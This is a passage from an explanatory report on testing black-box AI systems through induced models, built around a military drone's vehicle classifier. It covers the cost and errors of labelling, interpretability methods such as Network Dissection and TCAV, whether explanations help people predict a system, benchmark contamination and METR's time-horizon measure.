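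The drone's training frames come with task labels such as "truck", but usually with no note of fog, shadow or range.

| What the tester wants | Labels to add |
|---|---|
| A tree over readable columns | none, unless a column is missing |
| A LIME or RISE map of one image | none |
| A rule about images in human terms | a factor label on every frame, for each factor in the rule |
| A list of the features that parts of a network respond to | outlines of those features, or sets of example images |
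| The system's error rate | correct task labels |

### Outlining every feature

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) describes a method that closely fits the feature labelling Porter and colleagues may have had in mind. DARPA's explainable AI programme helped fund a longer paper on the method, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017).

The method identifies what each *unit* in an image network detects. A unit is one of the network's internal channels, and it responds more strongly to some parts of an image than to others. Bau and colleagues combined several existing image collections into one, called Broden, to interpret these responses.

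| Kind of label | Number of labels | Average images per label |
|---|---|---|
| Scene | 468 | 38 |
| Object | 584 | 491 |
| Part of an object | 234 | 854 |
| Material | 32 | 1,703 |
| Texture | 47 | 140 |
| Colour | 11 | 59,250 |

A program can generate the colour labels. The other labels make up about 565,000 image-label pairs. Scene and texture labels apply to the whole image, but each of the remaining 541,000 pairs needs an outline of the labelled region. If each outline took one minute, drawing them all would take about 9,000 hours. Bau and colleagues avoided this work by reusing existing outlines. A tester with overhead footage of trucks might have to draw every outline.

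Network Dissection then works as follows:

1. It runs every image through the network and records how strongly the unit responds at each place.
2. It marks the places with the strongest 0.5% of responses.
3. It compares the marked area with the outlines of each concept, across all the images:

   score = area in both ÷ area in either

4. If the best score is above 0.04, the unit counts as a detector for that concept.

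For example, if a unit marks 1,000 pixels, shadows cover 4,000, and 500 pixels are in both areas, the score is 500 ÷ 4,500, or 0.11. The threshold of 0.04 is low: when both areas are 1,000 pixels, an overlap of 77 pixels is enough, so more than 90% of what a "shadow detector" marks could be outside the shadows. Bau and colleagues report that using other thresholds changed the number of detectors but not how the networks ranked.

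Human raters also judged the labels. They looked at the image patches that most activated each unit and decided whether the label described them. In the deepest of five layers, they accepted 71% of the method's labels, compared with 91% of labels written by people. In the layer nearest the image, they accepted only 37% of the method's labels, compared with 82% of those written by people. Broden had too few colours and textures to describe most of the units in that layer. A unit that responds consistently to something missing from the labels will still score badly.

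A missing detector doesn't show that a network ignores a concept either. Bau and colleagues mixed the units in one layer of a network in a way that later layers could undo, so the network could still give exactly the same outputs. The number of distinct concepts with a detector nevertheless fell by 80%. A tester who finds no unit that detects fog still has to test the system in fog.

### Collecting a few examples instead

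Outlines are unnecessary if a set of example images can define the concept. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues introduced Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV) in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017). To study stripes with TCAV, the user collects pictures of striped things and random pictures. In some of their experiments, 30 pictures from a search engine were enough to define a concept.

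TCAV runs both sets through the network and records the responses in one layer. It fits a simple classifier that separates the two sets, and takes the direction that leads from the random pictures towards the striped ones. This direction is the concept activation vector, *v*. For each image *x* of the class under study, such as zebras, TCAV then calculates

S(*x*) = ∇h(*x*) · *v*

where ∇h(*x*) is the gradient of the network's zebra score with respect to the responses in that layer. If S is positive, a small step towards "striped" would raise the score. The final result is

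TCAV score = images of the class with S above zero ÷ all images of the class

If a step towards "shadow" raised the truck score on 180 of 200 truck frames, the TCAV score would be 0.90. The size of the effect on each frame wouldn't matter, because the TCAV score counts only its direction.

Any two sets of pictures produce a vector, even if both are random. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with different random pictures, and keep a concept only if its scores differ reliably from 0.5. The repeats take computer time but no extra labelling, so twelve concepts might need only 360 chosen pictures.

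But the examples can contain unwanted cues. Pictures of fog rarely contain crisp shadows, so a vector for fog may partly represent missing shadows. Kim and colleagues suggest comparing related concepts by fitting the classifier to separate one set of examples from the other. To separate fog from missing shadows, the tester would again need pictures taken under heavy cloud.

Network Dissection needs the responses of the network's internal units, and TCAV needs gradients as well, so a tester who sees only outputs can use neither. They also don't produce a tree that predicts the system's next answer. To build one, the tester still needs factor labels on the probes. But a concept vector can make these labels easier to collect, because it can sort pictures by how strongly they resemble examples of the concept. A tester could calculate the vector in another network that is open to inspection, then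 use it to find frames that are probably foggy and have a person check them.

### What factor labels cost

For whole-frame labels such as "fog: yes", the labour is simple to estimate:

hours = frames × factors × seconds per label ÷ 3,600

Labelling the 18,445 frames for checking an induced model would take one annotator about 307 hours, or nearly eight working weeks, with twelve factors per frame and an assumed five seconds per label. Labelling the 657,000 probes for fitting a tree with a guarantee would take about 10,950 hours, or more than five working years. If three people label every frame so that a majority can decide, both figures triple.

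Much of this work is avoidable. The drone's records can supply its height and speed, and the time and position of a flight give the angle of the sun. If such records cover seven of the twelve factors, labelling time falls from 307 hours to 128. An annotator can also label a whole clip at once, since conditions such as fog seldom change within a few seconds. Labelling by clip saves the least time on a good checking set, because its frames come from many different flights.

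Labelling in stages saves more time. The tester could label all twelve factors on 5,000 frames, which takes 83 hours, and grow the tree from those frames. Each checking frame then needs labels only for the factors on its path through the tree. In the running example, every frame needs a label for body length, but only frames with long vehicles also need one for shadow. Half the vehicles are short, so the average frame needs one and a half labels, and labelling all 18,445 checking frames takes 38 hours. The total is about 122 hours. A tester who also wants to report fidelity separately in fog would need about 26 hours more to label the checking frames for fog.

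Labelling enough frames to guarantee a tree's fit in advance is a "huge" task, but fitting a tree to fewer labelled frames and checking it afterwards is not.

### What wrong factor labels do

Annotators who spend five seconds on each label will make mistakes. In the running example, the camera system errs on 80 of 200 foggy frames and 20 of 800 clear ones. If annotators mislabel 10% of each kind, they will label 20 foggy frames as clear and 80 clear frames as foggy.

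| Label on the frame | Frames | System's errors | Apparent error rate | True error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foggy | 260 | 74 | 28.5% | 40% |
| Clear | 740 | 26 | 3.5% | 2.5% |

The system now seems safer in fog than it is, and labelling more frames at the same quality won't change that. The tester can correct the figures by having an expert recheck a sample from each group. Here the expert would find that about 69% of the frames marked foggy are really foggy and 97% of those marked clear are really clear, and the tester can use these shares to calculate the true rates. The correction assumes that the labelling mistakes are random. If annotators mainly overlook light fog, and the system performs well in light fog, the corrected rate will be wrong too.

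Wrong labels also make a good induced model look poor. The tree that includes shadow has a fidelity of 96%. If 10% of the shadow labels are wrong, its measured fidelity drops to about 91.6%, even though neither the system nor the rule has changed. That is only slightly better than the 90% for a tree that uses only length, so a tester might drop shadow from the tree, although it predicts most of the system's failures.

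Labelling errors have the greatest effect on rare conditions. In 100,000 frames, of which 200 show snow, an annotator who is wrong 1% of the time will mark about 1,196 frames as snowy, but only 198 of those will show snow. Rechecking all 1,196 takes less than two hours and removes nearly all the false snow labels, so it is well worth doing before calculating an error rate for snow.

### When the correct answers are wrong

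Mistakes in task labels matter when the tester wants to know which of the system's answers are errors.

Such mistakes are common even in the test sets that researchers use to compare systems. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, examined ten widely used collections of images, text and sound. They estimated that an average of at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong. The rate ranged from 0.15% for a set of handwritten digits to about 10% for a set of quick drawings.

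Northcutt and colleagues used a program to compare each label with the predictions of a model that had not trained on that item, and to flag labels that were implausible given those predictions. Five paid workers from Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing site, then checked each flagged item, except in the two largest collections, where they checked only a sample. If fewer than three of the five agreed with the original label, the researchers counted it as an error. On average, the workers confirmed 51% of the flags. The 3.3% is a minimum because nobody checked the unflagged items.

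For ImageNet, the program flagged 5,440 of 50,000 images, so workers had to check only 11% of the set. They confirmed 2,916 errors, but a majority agreed on the program's replacement label for only 1,428. In 597 cases both labels applied, and in the rest the workers either rejected both or reached no majority. Relabelling can't settle such cases until somebody changes the categories, for example by deciding what to call a pickup with a covered bed.

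A label error rate of 3.3% can exceed the error rate of a good system. In clear weather, the camera system makes 25 errors per 1,000 frames. If 33 of the 1,000 task labels are wrong at random, about 56 answers will disagree with their labels. More than half of these disagreements will come from wrong labels, so a tester who tried to explain them would mostly be studying the annotators' mistakes.

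The tester should recheck the frames where the system and the label disagree, and a random sample of those where they agree. Rechecking only the disagreements works if the labelling mistakes are random, but fails if the system has learned to repeat them. Northcutt and colleagues found signs of such learning. On the mislabelled images, larger models matched the original wrong labels more often than smaller models did, and matched the corrected labels less often. If annotators regularly called covered trucks "cars" and the camera system learned to do the same, the system and the label would agree, and rechecking the disagreements would miss the mistake.

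Northcutt and colleagues found that correcting the labels did not change how models ranked on the two image collections they studied in detail. But on corrected ImageNet labels, the small network ResNet-18 would rank above the larger ResNet-50 if the share of originally mislabelled images rose by just 6%.

### Who may do the labelling

Bau and colleagues and Northcutt and colleagues both relied on Mechanical Turk, which spreads short tasks among many strangers. A military programme can't do this with classified footage, because only people with a security clearance and a need to see the material may handle it, and only on approved computers. Even unclassified footage may reveal how well a sensor performs, and a list of factors to label may reveal which weaknesses the testers suspect.

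The work then falls to a small group of people who have other duties. Five cleared analysts who could each spare 30 hours a week would finish 307 hours of labelling in about two weeks, but 10,950 hours would take them 73 weeks. Even without counting labelling, Porter and colleagues doubted that the testing workforce had enough expertise, tools and training for model induction. However, trained analysts may recognise military vehicles better than crowdworkers, so their labels might need less rechecking.

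### Letting a model do the labelling

Since 2020, language models have changed how much work relabelling takes. Some now accept images, so a tester can submit each frame with the question "Is there fog in this picture?" and record the answer as a factor label. The tester can also submit frames on which the system failed and ask what they have in common. The reply might suggest a factor that nobody had thought of, but that factor is only a hypothesis until the tester checks it on other frames.

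Detailed evidence on how well automatic factor labels work comes from work on text. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) had the language model GPT-4o rate 16,108 test questions on 18 scales. Most of the scales measure how much of an ability or a kind of knowledge a question demands, from 0 (none) to 5 or more. A puzzle about what one person believes another is thinking might score 4 for modelling other minds and 0 for working with numbers. Each scale has a guide with three examples for every level.

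This produced 289,944 ratings. At an assumed one minute each, a person would need about 4,800 hours to supply them.

To test GPT-4o's ratings, five people rated a sample of the questions and then agreed on a consensus. Zhou and colleagues measured agreement with an index that is 1 when raters agree perfectly and near 0 when they agree no more than random ratings would. Values above 0.7 are usually considered good. The five people averaged 0.83 among themselves, and GPT-4o averaged 0.86 with their consensus. The index counts near misses as partial agreement, so 0.86 doesn't mean that 86% of the ratings were identical.

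Zhou and colleagues then used the ratings to predict whether each of 15 language models would answer a given question correctly. For each model, they trained a random forest on the 18 ratings and a measure of how hard the answer was to guess. The forest closely resembles an induced model, but it needs task labels because it predicts whether an answer will be right, not what the answer will be.

They scored the forests by how often the forests gave a higher chance of success to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong. Guessing would score 0.5. On new questions from familiar tasks, the forests averaged 0.84, the same as a language model that Zhou and colleagues had trained on the text of the questions. On new tasks, the forests scored 0.81 and the language model 0.79. On new benchmarks, which are whole collections of tasks, the forests fell to 0.75, and the alternatives dropped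 much further. Factors that people can name thus held up better than patterns in the wording on new tasks and benchmarks, which is where testers want to use an induced model.

Microsoft's web page about the method, *ADeLe*, gives a more favourable figure of about 88% accuracy in predicting performance on new tasks. In the 2025 paper, 0.88 is the forest's score for predicting GPT-4o alone on familiar tasks, and it measures how well the forest ranks questions, not the share of its predictions that were right.

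The choice of factors made a large difference. In the supplement to the journal version of the paper, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) report a simpler test in which GPT-4o only rated each question's difficulty from 1 to 5. Forests trained on that single rating scored 0.73 on familiar tasks, compared with 0.84 for forests trained on the full set of factors. Performance levelled off after about eight well-chosen factors, especially on unfamiliar material, but the most useful factors differed between families of models. A tester could therefore label a small sample for many factors and the remaining data for only the useful ones, but should repeat the selection for each new system.

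The annotator needn't be a commercial service, which helps when the data is classified. An organisation can run DeepSeek-V3 on its own computers, and that model's agreement with the human consensus was 0.83. The much smaller LLaMA-3.1-8B reached 0.74, and the forests trained on its ratings scored 0.80 on familiar tasks and 0.71 on new benchmarks.

### Checking the annotator

An automatic annotator is another black box, so its labels need testing too. The human consensus covered 900 of the 289,944 ratings, or 50 on each scale. If an annotator were badly wrong on 5% of questions, a sample of 50 would have about an 8% chance of including none of those mistakes. Some of GPT-4o's ratings were far from the consensus. For example, people rated a question about the results of fertilisation at 0 for the knowledge of applied science it demands, and GPT-4o rated it at 4.

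Another risk is that the annotator and the system will fail on the same inputs, particularly when they are the same model. Zhou and colleagues tested for this by checking whether GPT-4o's disagreements with the human ratings correlated with its wrong answers. The correlation averaged −0.06 over the 18 scales, which suggests little connection. But positive and negative values cancel out in an average, and the correlations on individual scales ranged from −0.35 to 0.38. With 50 questions per scale, some of that spread is noise, so the result is only mildly reassuring.

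For the drone, a weakness shared by the annotator and the camera system could hide the failure the tester is looking for. Suppose the annotator is an image model that overlooks 20 of the 200 foggy frames and makes no other mistakes. If it overlooks them at random, the error rate in the remaining 180 is still 40%. But if haze that hides a truck's shadow also confuses the annotator, all 20 may be frames on which the camera system failed. The apparent error rate in fog would then be 60 out of 180, or 33%.

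The ratings by Zhou and colleagues concern written questions. Microsoft says that researchers could extend the method to systems that handle images or act in the physical world, but good agreement on text is little evidence of good agreement on shadows in aerial footage, so the tester has to measure agreement on the drone's own frames. A random sample of 738 frames would be enough to estimate the annotator's error rate on each factor to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence for any one factor. At five seconds a label, a person would need about 12 hours to label the sample for twelve factors, compared with 307 hours for the whole checking set. If the annotator passes, most of the work that Porter and colleagues expected is unnecessary.

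Rare conditions are the exception. If snow appears in one frame out of 500, a sample of 738 frames would contain only one or two snowy ones. A person can recheck every frame the annotator marks as snowy, but finding the snowy frames it missed is much harder. If it misses one snowy frame in ten, someone would have to look through about 15,000 random frames to be 95% sure of finding even one of the misses. Checking the annotator on flights that the weather log records as snowy is far quicker.

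## How can a tester tell whether the induced model is good enough?

Once the frames are labelled, the tester can check the induced model against the system. Porter and colleagues treat this as an attempt to prove the model wrong, since a few well-chosen trials can do that, but correct predictions can never prove the model true. They would therefore run fewer trials in the middle of the operational space and more at its edges, where the system's behaviour is more likely to be unexpected.

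Take the tree that asks about body length and then about shadow. The tester could check it like this:

1. The tester writes down a prediction before the trial. The system calls 80% of trucks in fog cars, and the tree attributes this to the missing shadows. It should therefore also call about 80% of trucks cars under heavy cloud.
2. The tester runs the system's real decision software on cloudy scenes in a simulator.
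3. If the results don't fit, the tester first rules out ordinary faults. A broken sensor or a corrupted file is no evidence against the tree.
4. The tester then works out whether the tree uses the wrong factor or is merely too simple, revises it, and returns to step 1 with fresh inputs.
5. Once the predictions hold in the simulator, the tester repeats some of them in live trials.

Step 3 is harder when a system works in stages. A tester may understand perfectly how a drone chooses its route and still predict the wrong turn because the drone misidentified something at an earlier stage.

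Live trials check the simulator as well as the tree, for example when the tree predicts "car" for a group of scenes that the tester can both simulate and stage.

| System's usual answer in the simulator | System's usual answer live | What the tester should suspect |
|---|---|---|
| car | car | nothing yet |
| truck | truck | the tree |
| truck | car | the simulator |
| car | truck | the simulator, and also the tree if it came from simulated frames |

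Porter and colleagues prefer to estimate the probability that a model is acceptable in each condition, rather than give it an overall pass or fail, which would not show the tester what to improve. They describe a statistical method for doing this with simulators, and a simple version also works for an induced model. Suppose the tester wants the tree to agree with the system at least 80% of the time, and in live trials it agrees on 39 of 40 clear scenes and 9 of 10 foggy ones. If the tester starts by treating every rate of agreement as equally likely, the tree has a 99.9% chance of meeting the standard in clear weather but only a 68% chance in fog, so the next trials should take place in fog.

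### When the system does better than predicted

Suppose the simulator shows the system five trucks under heavy cloud, and the system correctly answers "truck" each time. The programme's managers may count five passes, but the tree is almost certainly wrong, because if it were right, the system would identify all five trucks only about once in 3,000 attempts. This casts doubt on everything else the tester has inferred from the tree.

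Perhaps the system fails in fog because fog blurs the outlines of vehicles. If so, it should also fail on a sunny day with a dirty lens, where the tree predicts success because the trucks still have shadows. The unexpected success under cloud is therefore an early warning of this failure, and a tester who investigates only failures will miss the warning.

### Why average fidelity misleads

The next table compares two trees on 1,000 operational frames. One uses only length, so in this example it always classifies the vehicle correctly and never predicts an error.

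| Frames | Number | Agreement of the length-only tree | Agreement of the tree with length and shadow |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 90% | 96% |
| Clear | 800 | 97.5% | 97.5% |
| Foggy | 200 | 60% | 90% |
| Those the system gets right | 900 | 100% | 97.8% |
| Those the system gets wrong | 100 | 0% | 80% |

The trees differ by only six points overall but by 80 points on the system's errors. The tester should also count false alarms. Of the 100 errors the second tree predicts, 80 occur and 20 do not. These error counts require task labels and are less precise than the overall score, because with only 100 errors the 80% figure could be off by about eight points.

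A tester who wants a single score can give the system's errors more weight. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, recommend over-sampling a system's errors when testing whether explanations help someone predict its answers. In their experiments, the system had answered half the test inputs wrongly, so anyone who always predicted the correct answer would score 50%. On such a set, the length-only tree would score 50% and the other tree about 89%. Neither figure estimates fidelity in ordinary use, so the tester should report the ordinary score as well.

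The fidelity a tester should demand depends on how people will use the model. Agreement of 90% in fog is enough for a commander deciding whether to ground the drone on foggy days, but too low for someone who needs to know whether the drone will recognise one particular truck. Porter and colleagues likewise expect testers and soldiers in the field to need different models of the same system.

### Rudin's case for readable systems

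In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) rejects imitations altogether for high-stakes decisions. A readable model that copied a black box perfectly would make the black box unnecessary, so an imitation that people use alongside the original must be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the original 90% of the time, it is wrong 10% of the time, and a user who can't tell when has no good reason to trust either model. If the black box has a fault, its owners have two models to troubleshoot.

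Reporting fidelity by condition answers part of this objection. The length-only tree has the same 90% fidelity as the model in Rudin's example, but most of its disagreements occur in fog. A tester can use it in clear weather and disregard it in fog. For conditions that nobody has recorded, though, Rudin is right that the tester can't tell a good prediction from a bad one.

Rudin would instead build systems that people can read from the start, and she disputes that this usually makes them less accurate. COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts use in bail and parole decisions, takes more than 130 factors as input. Rudin reports that a three-rule model based on age and the number of past crimes predicts re-arrest equally well. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's power grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Her team gained more by reading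 the models, finding mistakes in the data and correcting them.

Researchers in DARPA's programme found exceptions to the trade-off it had assumed between performance and explainability. Turek's 2021 presentation *Explainable AI (XAI)* describes a technique that compares the evidence behind a network's answer with the evidence the network learned from in training. Using this comparison to correct the network's answers raised its accuracy on aircraft photographs from 87.5% to 88.9%.

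Rudin's argument is strongest for tables with meaningful columns. She accepts that deep learning has greatly improved computer vision, but thinks designers can make some of those systems more readable without losing accuracy. Her advice is also more useful to whoever commissions the drone than to a tester who receives a finished network.

### Rival models and the wrong cues

Different induced models can fit the same answers equally well. A tree that splits on fog has the same 96% fidelity as one that splits on shadow, and another 1,000 frames of the same kind would not separate them. The five trucks under heavy cloud do, because the system has an 88% chance of getting all five right if fog itself causes the errors, but a 0.03% chance if missing shadows cause them. It got all five right, which favours the fog tree by about 2,750 to one.

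A tester should therefore keep every model with similar fidelity, not only the best one, and look for inputs on which they disagree. Porter and colleagues note that trials which can't distinguish competing models may be of little help, and that some statistical designs select trials that can.

Even very high agreement does not show that a system uses the same cues as its induced model. In Rudin's example, the news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores of the COMPAS program, found that race helped to predict them, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend only on factors such as age and criminal history, which correlate with race in the data. A model that used race could then predict the scores fairly well even though COMPAS did not use it. She suggests calling such models "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

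For someone who only wants predictions, an induced model can use the wrong cue without harm as long as that cue keeps varying with the right one. If clear weather and shadows always went together, either tree would predict the drone's answers. The tester's concern is that one may occur without the other on some future mission. In the COMPAS dispute, the cue itself mattered, because the accusation was about what the program takes into account.

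The best way to address both problems is to change one cue while holding the others fixed, as with the diagnostic inputs for the car at the road's edge, though the tester must first guess correctly which cue to change.

### Can explanations reveal an unsuspected cue?

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues planted misleading cues in the training data of image networks. For example, they put a hospital's tag on hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty, and they trained other networks on images with a striped pattern or a blurred background. To confirm that a network relied on a cue, they added it to images that the network had placed in other classes. They counted a network as defective if more than 85% of those images switched to the class with the planted cue, and as normal if fewer than 10%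 did, whichever cue was added.

The researchers tried three kinds of explanation: gradient maps of influential pixels, TCAV's concept scores, and rankings of the training images that most influenced an answer. When they knew about the tag and tested images that contained it, all three could help confirm that a network relied on it. None reliably exposed a cue that the user did not already know. The pixel maps and TCAV had trouble with the blurred background even when the researchers knew to look for it.

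The pixel maps also gave false alarms. Adebayo and colleagues compared each map with an ideal one that highlighted only the tag, on a scale where 1 means identical. For dog photographs, the simplest gradient maps averaged 0.71 for the network that relied on the tag and 0.76 for the normal network, so a tester who judged by these maps could easily have rejected the normal network instead of the one that relied on the tag.

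In a separate experiment, 200 people rated whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half of them had trained a machine-learning model before. These are the median ratings for the defective classifier:

| Explanation | Without a warning about possible false cues | With a warning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| Pixel map | 3 | 3 |
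| TCAV | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 |

Explanations made people more doubtful, but only those given both a warning and TCAV rejected the classifier. The students in the LIME experiment with wolves and huskies did much better, though the misleading snow was plainly visible in their photographs.

All three methods in the study read a network's internals rather than building a decision tree from its answers, so the results apply only indirectly to trees. The researchers' check was to add a cue and count how many answers changed. This needs only inputs and outputs, so a tester can use it on any black box, but only for a cue that somebody has already named. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) presents a way to compare all types of explanation on their ability to expose unknown cues and argues, more hopefully, that some may be effective.

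### Do explanations help people predict a system?

A program can calculate a tree's fidelity, but a commander who uses the tree also has to understand it and apply it correctly. Researchers measure how well people do this by asking them to predict a system's answers. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes two versions of the task. In forward simulation, people use an explanation to predict the answer to a given input. In counterfactual simulation, they see one input with its answer and explanation, then predict the answer to a changed version of that input. For the drone, they might see a truck in sunlight and predict the answer with the shadow removed.

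According to Turek, about 12,700 people took part in the user studies of DARPA's programme, and researchers guided about 1,900 of them through the experiments. Two of the main findings were that explanations help only when the task is hard enough, and that they help more when the system is wrong, particularly in unusual cases. The effort of interpreting an explanation can also make people perform worse. In one study, radiologists saw example images chosen to explain how a program detected collapsed lungs. They predicted the program's answers better than they identified the condition, so they were probably not just giving their own diagnoses. Turek does not compare them with radiologists who saw no explanations, so the result doesn't show how much the examples helped.

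DARPA's explainable AI programme did not produce one overall figure for the benefit of explanations. Its managers and evaluator wrote in *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program* (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021) that they had planned to test the research teams on common problems, but decided they would learn more from a variety of problems. They concluded that no single kind of explanation suits everyone and that measuring an explanation's effectiveness still needs much more work.

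In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) showed 28 volunteers the language model GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions and asked them to predict its answers to altered versions of the questions. The volunteers were right 61.4% of the time without GPT-4's explanations and 63.4% of the time with them, a difference of 14 questions out of 700 that could well be chance. Their average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. A tester who only asked operators whether an explanation had helped would probably be badly misled.

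The volunteers' comments suggest that they predicted best when an explanation stated a criterion that also applied to the altered question. Some abandoned a correct prediction because of persuasive details that had no bearing on the new answer. A short decision tree consists entirely of criteria, which may be an advantage over free text, though Hong and Roth did not test trees.

Because studies with people are expensive, some researchers use language models instead to predict the system's answers. *ConSim* (2025) gives a language model a description of the task and examples of the system's answers, optionally with explanations, and the language model then predicts the system's answers to new inputs. Poché and colleagues extended this work to other kinds of explanation and found only small gains for three of the four language models they tried.

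On several datasets, a language model that knew only the task and the class names scored above 70% at predicting the system's answers, although half of those answers were wrong. To reach 70%, it had to match at least 40% of the system's errors without seeing any of its answers. Poché and colleagues suspect that the language models mostly solved the task themselves and made little use of the explanations. Hiding the class names created another problem, because the highest-scoring "explanation" then only revealed which class was which and contained nothing about how the system worked.

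Language models may also be poor substitutes for people. Hong and Roth had both people and two language models make predictions. The models used explanations from GPT-4 and two other systems, which improved the stronger model's predictions by an average of about 15 percentage points and the weaker one's by about 31. People saw only GPT-4's explanations and improved by two points. On the questions that people also answered, a language model made the same prediction as they did only about 60% of the time.

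Researchers also disagree about language models' explanations of their own answers. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) gives reasons to doubt that these explanations reflect the real causes. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes judging them by whether they help an observer predict the model's answers to related inputs. The same test would work for the drone's tree. The tester could give the tree to half the operators and ask all of them to predict the system's answers to the same frames, including many that the system gets wrong. Operators without the tree would presumably name the correct vehicle even when the system doesn't, so the difference in accuracy between the groups would show what the tree adds.

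### Building the system from modules

The developer can reduce some of these difficulties by dividing the system into modules that pass each other information people can understand. Porter and colleagues sketch a vision system in which one module finds edges, the next joins them into corners, and later ones assemble shapes and recognise objects. Each module can still be a neural network, so the design keeps some of the performance of learned systems.

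Suppose the drone's first module estimates a vehicle's length and height from the pixels, and the second uses only those two numbers to choose between "truck" and "car". If lengths range from 2 to 20 metres and heights from 1 to 5 metres, in steps of 10 centimetres, the second module has 7,421 possible inputs. A computer can generate all of them and record the module's answer to each without any footage.

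The first module still needs realistic frames labelled with the vehicles' true dimensions. It may also have learned to judge length from shadows, in which case the hidden cue remains. But the tester can now see that the module reports an eight-metre truck in fog as four metres long, which locates the fault much more precisely than the final answer "car" would. If the developer later replaces the second module, the tester can check the new one mostly with generated numbers.

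Good results for separate modules do not guarantee a good system. If a system has five modules that are each right 98% of the time, and any mistake spoils the final answer, the system will be right about 90% of the time when the mistakes are independent, and 98% of the time when all five modules fail on the same foggy frames. Modules can also send information back to earlier ones, and the system may behave in ways that no module does alone.

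Porter and colleagues therefore suggest testing the modules separately and then in longer and longer chains. One series of tests starts with the last module and adds earlier ones, while another starts with the first and adds later ones. In the first series, the tester can use generated values until the module that reads the pixels joins the chain, and then needs frames again. The second series needs frames from the start. Modular design removes most of the need for recorded data in testing the later modules, but not in testing perception or in the final check of the whole system.

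The Department of Defense's 2025 guidebook on autonomous systems also recommends breaking missions and systems into parts and testing them repeatedly. But a tester can't divide a finished network into meaningful modules, so a programme that wants to test a system in parts has to ask for a modular design before the developer starts work.

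## Does the need for operational inputs hold for language models and agents?

Testers still need realistic inputs to predict how a language model behaves in use. Drone footage is scarce because somebody has to fly the drone, but a chatbot's users constantly supply such inputs, already in the form the system receives. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, could draw on about 1.3 million real conversations with OpenAI's models. The company that built a model holds nearly all of this data, however, so outsiders mostly have to use public test questions or write their own tasks.

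### Public questions may be in the training data

Developers train language models on text from across the web, where researchers also publish test questions and answers. A model may therefore have already trained on the test it is given. This problem, known as *contamination*, is a form of leakage, and outsiders find it hard to rule out because they usually can't search the training data.

Suppose a model can solve 90% of short questions and 30% of long ones. On a public test with 500 of each, it should score 60%. If it has memorised the answers to 200 of the long questions, it will score 74% and appear to solve 58% of the long ones. An induced model fitted to these results would greatly understate how much length matters, and adding more public questions with the same share of memorised answers wouldn't correct the error.

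A tester can look for contamination by writing new questions and comparing scores on the old and new sets. With 1,000 questions in each set and scores in this range, a gap of more than about four points is unlikely to be chance. But the new questions may be harder, as the replacement photographs for ImageNet turned out to be. Keeping the questions private from the start is safer. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has private tasks. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, open-source models can attempt them only through providers that retain no data.

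### A model with one factor

METR also produces a well-known measurement of *agents*, language models equipped with tools to work through a task in many steps. The measurement amounts to an induced model, though METR doesn't call it that. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced it as the *50% time horizon*, the length of task that an agent has a 50% chance of completing. A task's length is the time a skilled person needs to complete it, which is usually much longer than the agent takes.

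METR estimates the horizon as follows:

1. Skilled contractors attempt each task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long.
2. The agent attempts each task several times, typically six or eight. Each attempt counts as a pass or a failure.
3. A program fits a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from near 100% for very short tasks to near zero for very long ones.

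The curve has the form

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−β × log₂(*h* ÷ *t*)))

where *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The program looks for the *h* and β that best fit the observed passes and failures. When *t* equals *h*, the logarithm is zero and the chance is 50%. For an agent with a horizon of two hours and a β of 0.7, the curve gives these predictions:

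| Human time | Predicted chance of success |
|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 80% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 8 hours | 20% |

In model induction terms, the time a human takes is the factor label, and whether the agent passes or fails depends on a task label. The curve predicts only whether the agent will succeed, so it covers much less than the capability models learned for planning agents, which also predict side effects.

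The curve has only two numbers to fit, so it needs far fewer probes than a decision tree. The suite is still less varied than its size suggests. METR (2026), in a note on its modelling assumptions, describes about 230 tasks in about 80 families of similar tasks. Eight attempts at each task would make about 1,840 runs, but many would repeat the same task or a close relative, much as successive frames of video do.

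Task length alone also leaves a lot unexplained. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest, though the curve gives it roughly a 50% chance on all of them. Something other than length must separate the tasks it always completes from those it never does, and a tester who identified that factor could make much better predictions.

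Even task length affects difficulty less regularly than the curve implies. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, replacing the fixed relation between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve. Difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take humans two minutes and those that take 30, but elsewhere it was close to the assumed relation. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

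### Running out of long tasks

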